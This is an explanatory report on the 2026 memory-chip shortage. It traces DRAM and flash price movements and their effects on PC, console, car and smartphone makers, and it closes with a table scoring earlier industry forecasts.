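HBM contract prices fell in early 2026, which is one reason DRAM revenue grew by only 81% in the first quarter while conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled. Revenue rose 62.5% at SK Hynix, which depends most on HBM, compared with 93.4% at Samsung. Jeff Kim of KB Securities had predicted that ordinary memory would become more profitable than HBM, and these prices suggest he was right.

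That did little to help PC and phone makers, because "ordinary memory" includes server modules. TrendForce found that cloud companies accepted price increases more readily than other customers, who then had to accept them too to keep their share of the supply.

### The spring pause

For a few weeks in spring, the shortage seemed to be easing. The Tom's Hardware article *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall* reported that the price of a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip had fallen about 5% in a month, the first monthly fall since February 2025. The chip still cost $74.10, compared with $3.20 a year earlier. A DDR5 chip of the same capacity had fallen by a similar percentage, to $37.20, and some 32GB kits on Amazon and in Chinese shops were up to 30% cheaper.

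Flash prices fell further, and by the end of April the spot price had dropped 30–40% because buyers refused to pay what sellers had been asking, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). Sellers of DDR4 also cut their prices, but few customers came back.

Memory companies in Taiwan argued that this showed weak consumer demand rather than a turn in the whole market. TrendForce summarised their case on 31 March, including their estimate that a change in spot prices takes one to two months to affect shipments. The companies had a commercial interest in sounding confident, but they were right about DRAM. Contract prices kept rising throughout the pause and were forecast to rise another 58–63% in the second quarter.

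Even contract talks became less frantic for a while. PC makers were selling fewer computers and needed chips less urgently, so suppliers stopped taking turns to announce price increases, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Apr. 2026* (2026).

Memory prices kept rising for phone makers. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated on 14 May that LPDDR4X, an older type of memory found in cheaper phones, would cost at least 70–75% more in the second quarter than in the first. Samsung wanted the whole increase at once, while SK Hynix preferred smaller steps.

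The spot market then recovered. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* describes suppliers repeatedly raising their DDR5 quotes and buyers with urgent orders offering more. By 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, 62% more than in spring, according to 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. Such a chip holds 2GB, so the eight chips in a 16GB laptop would have cost about $298 in spring and $483 in November. Large laptop makers buy most of their memory under contract and pay less.

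Spot prices in April wrongly suggested that contract prices would fall. As in July 2019, the spot market was too small to move contract prices. It also included few of the most important customers, because cloud companies buy directly from memory makers.

### Why prices rose more slowly from July

In July, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise only 13–18% in the third quarter. PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and long-term agreements covered part of the server memory. Some of these agreements keep the price within a set range, so suppliers could not raise it as fast as market prices were rising.

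Memory makers were moving capacity from consumer products to servers, so prices could rise even where demand was weak. For example, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, had created less demand for GDDR7 graphics memory than suppliers hoped, and laptop makers were also buying less GDDR. Graphics memory prices still rose because suppliers used the capacity for other products.

TrendForce estimated that the supply of DRAM in 2026 was only 1% to 2% short of demand, which seems far too small a gap to make prices four times as high. The estimate presumably doesn't include demand that high prices had already destroyed. If a company cancels a cheap phone because the memory costs too much, it no longer needs the chips, and the measured gap shrinks. The gap is also a poor guide to how the shortage was shared, since cloud companies could outbid nearly everyone else.

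Module makers probably had a much larger shortfall. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported on 27 October that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Total DRAM shipments were still growing, so this forecast can't apply to all DRAM. It makes more sense for companies without long-term agreements.

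### PCs: more expensive parts and smaller drives

HP gave the clearest measure of how the price rise affected the cost of a PC's parts. Before the show, its chief executive had said that memory made up 15–18% of that cost. During 2026 the share rose to 35%.

That means the cost of memory more than doubled, because the total cost of parts rose too. In a PC with $500 worth of parts, memory would have accounted for $75 to $90. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory has to reach about $221 to $229 to make up 35% of the new total. That is 2.5 to 3 times the earlier amount, and it adds $131 to $154 to the cost of building the PC. The 15–20% price increases that IDC had reported in December 2025 would add $120 to $160 to the price of an $800 computer, which would roughly cover the extra memory cost but not any later rises.

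Shop prices followed slowly, as Sascha Krohn of Asus had expected. Apple kept its 14-inch MacBook Pro at $1,599 in January but raised prices in June. In July, TrendForce still predicted that laptops would become more expensive across the board as manufacturers used up their cheaper parts. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that laptops made with expensive memory were reaching shops in the fourth quarter and holding back sales.

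PC makers also put smaller SSDs in mainstream models to save money, as a Windows Central reporter had predicted at the show. His other prediction, that basic laptops would return to 8GB of memory, is harder to assess. Some shops were still selling 16GB laptops for under $500 at the end of the year, but IDC warned that this might be the last holiday season with such offers.

HP, Asus and Acer turned to China's CXMT for some of their DRAM. But CXMT was not a large supplier, and Chinese companies wanted its chips too.

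IDC's forecast for PC shipments worsened over the year. Its most pessimistic scenario before CES was a decline of 8.9% in 2026. In February it forecast a fall of 11.3% in 2026 and no change in 2027. By December it expected shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million. Gangwar (2026) reported the December figures in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, published by Android Authority on 3 December.

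A total of 227 million would be the lowest since 2005. The drop would hurt buyers of cheap computers most. *Think PC prices are bad now* (Hunt, 2026) reports IDC's view that memory costs had "decapitated" the bottom of the market and that sales would not recover even if demand for AI cooled. Steve Long of Lenovo had also said at CES that PCs were becoming more of a premium product, but he presented this as an opportunity.

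PC makers nevertheless kept buying all the memory they could, since they expected even less to be available in 2027. Suppliers were delivering the volumes they had promised for 2026 but planned to use more of their capacity for servers afterwards. The companies with the weakest sales were therefore adding to demand, much as Lenovo had with its stockpile a year earlier.

### Game hardware

Valve struggled to price the Steam Machine as memory costs rose, and missed its target of selling it in early 2026.

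Microsoft raised Xbox prices by $100 to $150. Before the show, TrendForce had expected memory and storage to reach 42% of the parts cost of an Xbox Series X by the third quarter. TrendForce had assumed much smaller price rises than those that followed, so the actual share may have been higher.

The outlook for graphics cards worsened during 2026, including for the older GPUs that Jensen Huang had been asked about reviving. In January the RTX 3060 looked attractive partly because it uses GDDR6, which was easier to get than GDDR7. By October some PC brands were considering GDDR6 again to save money, but 蘇 reports that suppliers were cutting production and gradually leaving that market. GDDR7 was also limited because it competes with server memory for the most advanced production lines. To revive the RTX 3060, Nvidia would have needed a large supply of memory that manufacturers were phasing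 out.

AMD's advice to keep an older AM4 computer and replace only the processor still made sense for people who had enough memory, but by late November anyone who needed more DDR4 had lost much of the saving. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip then cost $42.71 on the spot market, about 40% more per gigabyte than DDR5.

Companies that still made DDR4 benefited greatly from the shortage. Revenue at Taiwan's Nanya rose 60% in the first quarter and another 68.3% in the second, to $2.61 billion. PSMC, a smaller Taiwanese maker, licensed one of Micron's manufacturing processes and planned to expand. Even so, TrendForce expected the new Taiwanese DDR4 capacity to be less than the capacity the largest makers were cutting.

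### Cars

During the year, General Motors and Ford warned about the cost of memory, and an industry coalition appealed to the US government. Before the show, S&P had expected DRAM in new car contracts to cost 70–100% more in 2026, an increase it thought carmakers could absorb.

The added cost per car is small, but it adds up across a carmaker's output. Suppose a company builds two million vehicles a year with an average of $60 of DRAM in each. If the price doubles, it pays $120 million more a year. If the price rises fourfold, as it did for conventional DRAM as a whole, it pays $360 million more. A large carmaker can survive that, but the increase is big enough that its finance chief has to explain it to investors.

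Carmakers' contract prices may not have risen as steeply, since their contracts often run for longer than a quarter. The price phone makers paid for LPDDR4X, which many cars also use, still indicates the direction. It rose by about as much in the second quarter alone as S&P's lowest estimate for cars over the whole year. Demand held up better in cars than in televisions and set-top boxes, according to TrendForce, so carmakers were evidently still buying.

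### The disappearance of the cheap phone

Phone makers had the worst year on record. IDC revised its forecast for 2026 in February, May, August and December:

| IDC forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | +6–8% | not given |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14%, to $523 | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | up $100, to $550 | −1.1% |
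| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6%, to $581 | about 1.03 billion |
| December 2026 | −14% | +28.7% | −12.6%, to 953 million |

The February prices come from Popal and Jeronimo (2026). The May row comes from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), and the August figures for 2026 come from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* by Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026).

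The war between the United States and Iran also contributed to the fall in phone shipments. IDC said in May that the war had raised oil and transport costs, but it still considered memory the dominant problem. Its regional forecasts support that view. IDC expected the smallest fall, 6.3%, in North America, where most phones cost over $800. It forecast a 23% fall in the Middle East and Africa, where many phones are cheap, but that region was also closer to the war, so the 14% fall forecast for much of Asia is stronger evidence.

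Some manufacturers were more hopeful in the summer. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that companies in the industry thought smartphone shipments might fall by less than 10% in 2026. Shipments then fell 22% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million, the largest drop IDC had recorded (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, IDC, 2026).

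The December forecast for 2026 was milder than the one from August, but IDC had also cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. Some people may have bought earlier to avoid the next price increase, as IDC was advising them to do.

Phones priced under $200 account for the whole expected decline. IDC expected their shipments to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million decline it expected for the entire market, so shipments of phones above $200 would grow by about 39 million. Many of these would be the same kind of phone as before, with the price raised from, for example, $180 to $220.

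(Android Authority gives 285 million as an earlier forecast for 2026. It was IDC's previous forecast for 2027, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) makes clear.)

The cheapest models disappeared first because their profits were too small to absorb the rise in memory prices. TrendForce's figures imply that phone DRAM roughly tripled in price in the first half of 2026 and that flash rose nearly as much. If the memory in a $100 phone cost $15 at the end of 2025, it cost about $45 by the summer. The extra $30 is more than the manufacturer could hope to earn on the phone. Companies had sold over 170 million phones under $100 in 2025, but IDC concluded that such phones would not make economic sense even after the shortage ended.

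The average price rises when cheap phones disappear, as well as when individual prices go up, so the 28.7% rise doesn't mean that a particular phone became that much more expensive. Suppose 42% of phones cost $130 and the rest cost $690, which gives an average of $455, about the real figure for 2025. If the cheap ones fall to 19% of sales, their share in IDC's forecast for 2027, the average rises 28% to $584 without any change in either price.

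Individual phones also became more expensive, and IDC expected every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30%. But someone who always buys a $700 phone would see a smaller increase than the rise in the average price, while someone who always buys a $100 phone might no longer find one at that price.

IDC correctly expected before the show that Apple and Samsung would suffer least because they could secure memory far in advance. In May it predicted a fall of only 5.2% for Apple, compared with about 20% for Android phones, and expected Samsung to gain market share. Huawei also did well by keeping its prices steady or lowering them on new models. IDC raised its forecast for phones with Huawei's own operating system from 42 million to 62 million.

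The phone industry's total revenue may not fall. IDC expected sales of $650 billion in 2027, 1.9% more than in 2026, from far fewer phones. Manufacturers with expensive models can do well in such a market, though part of that money goes to memory makers.

### Flash turned first

In late November TrendForce lowered its forecasts for NAND flash. It cut the expected rise in fourth-quarter contract prices from 15–20% to 8–13%, and predicted that prices would stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. After that it expected all kinds of flash to become cheaper.

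The main reason was that Chinese cloud companies cut their orders of server SSDs for 2027, because they couldn't get enough AI processors, had large stocks of storage and were earning less from AI than they had hoped. American companies ordered more, but not enough to make up for it. Supply was also growing. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, reports that TrendForce expected flash makers to increase investment by 26.7% and output by 25–30% in 2027.

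Flash makers were adding production capacity, stacking more layers of cells on each chip and making more QLC. China's YMTC was also expanding, and had become flexible in price negotiations.

From early in the fourth quarter, several Chinese cloud companies also cut 2027 server DRAM orders not covered by long-term agreements. American companies quickly took the chips.

TrendForce expected DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, these increases would make DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expected smaller increases, with prices stable from about the middle of the year.

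Cheaper flash would let PC makers go back to larger drives. It would also help Phison's plan to replace some DRAM with an SSD, which high DRAM and flash prices had hurt. Phone and laptop buyers would notice less benefit, because the DRAM in those devices would still be getting more expensive.

### How long the memory makers expected it to last

Samsung told investors in October that the shortage would continue through 2028. Micron expected it to get worse through that year. SK Hynix had sold more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. Including deals still under negotiation, it counted nearly all of its capacity through 2029 as sold.

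These forecasts are compatible with TrendForce's expectation that prices would level off in the second half of 2027, because prices can stop rising while chips are still hard to get. If DRAM levels off at five times its old price, a maker of cheap phones is no better off, and a company without a supply agreement may still find nobody willing to sell.

All three memory makers benefit when customers believe that chips will stay scarce, so their statements are weaker evidence than the agreements, in which customers committed to buying. But the agreements don't prove that customers will need the memory. Buyers also placed double and triple orders in 2025, and a struggling cloud company might try to renegotiate.

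Module makers, which buy memory chips, were also worried about 2027. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that the imbalance between supply and demand would get worse as suppliers signed more long-term agreements. The article was based partly on remarks by Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group. These agreements guarantee memory to specific customers and leave less for companies that buy as they go. IDC estimated that long-term agreements and fixed AI orders already took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash.

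The biggest uncertainty was whether AI companies could keep paying. TrendForce noted that some cloud providers were spending more cash than they brought in, and that memory would take up a growing share of their budgets if prices stayed high. In November Elon Musk warned that delays in opening data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars more. Kim Yong-kwan, head of strategy for Samsung's chip business, told a conference that month that the smaller companies specialising in AI computing made up only about 8% of the market. According to 권, he saw little risk that their money problems would threaten the whole industry.

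During 2026, IDC pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In February it expected memory prices to stabilise by the middle of 2027, about 16 months later. In December it expected no relief until the second half of 2028, at least 19 months away.

### Forecasts from the show and what became of them

David McAfee of AMD made the forecast that was most clearly wrong. The three to six months he gave ran from about April to July. DDR5 kits became cheaper in some shops around April, but DRAM contract prices rose by around 60% in the same quarter, and the spot price of DDR5 later went well above its spring level.

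IDC said in December 2025 that the shortage would last "well into" 2027. Nobody can confirm this before 2027 begins, but prices were still rising and suppliers had already sold much of that year's output. IDC seems more likely to have been too optimistic than too gloomy. Even the device sales scenarios it called pessimistic were far too mild.

Christopher Moore's 2028 date was for useful output from Micron's new Idaho factory, which was still on schedule in June. An unnamed source in Las Vegas gave TweakTown a forecast of 2031, which went further than anything Samsung or SK Hynix has said publicly. By the end of the year, some industry sources were talking about 2029 or 2030, so 2031 looks less extreme than it did in January, though there is no more evidence for it.

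Wonjin Lee of Samsung made a forecast that could hardly have been wrong, saying only that the company would reach a point where it had to consider new prices.

| Who | Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Conventional DRAM up 55–60% in the first quarter | Up 93–98% | Much too low |
| David McAfee, AMD | Memory prices stabilise within three to six months | Contract prices rose in every quarter | Wrong |
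| Wonjin Lee, Samsung | Samsung will have to consider repricing its products | IDC expected every major phone brand to raise prices by 10–30% | Right about the pressure, but he made no firm prediction |
| Counterpoint | Average phone price up 6.9% in 2026 | IDC forecast a rise of 28.7% | Much too low |
| IDC, pessimistic scenario | Phone shipments down 5.2% and PC shipments down 8.9% in 2026 | IDC forecast falls of 14% and 13.9% | Too mild |
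| IDC | Shortage lasts "well into" 2027 | IDC expected no relief before the second half of 2028 | Cannot yet be judged, but likely to be right |
| Christopher Moore, Micron | No meaningful output from the first Idaho factory until 2028 | First wafers still planned for mid-2027 as of June | Cannot yet be judged |
| Unnamed source, TweakTown | Shortage lasts until 2031 | Samsung expected a shortage through 2028 | Cannot yet be judged |
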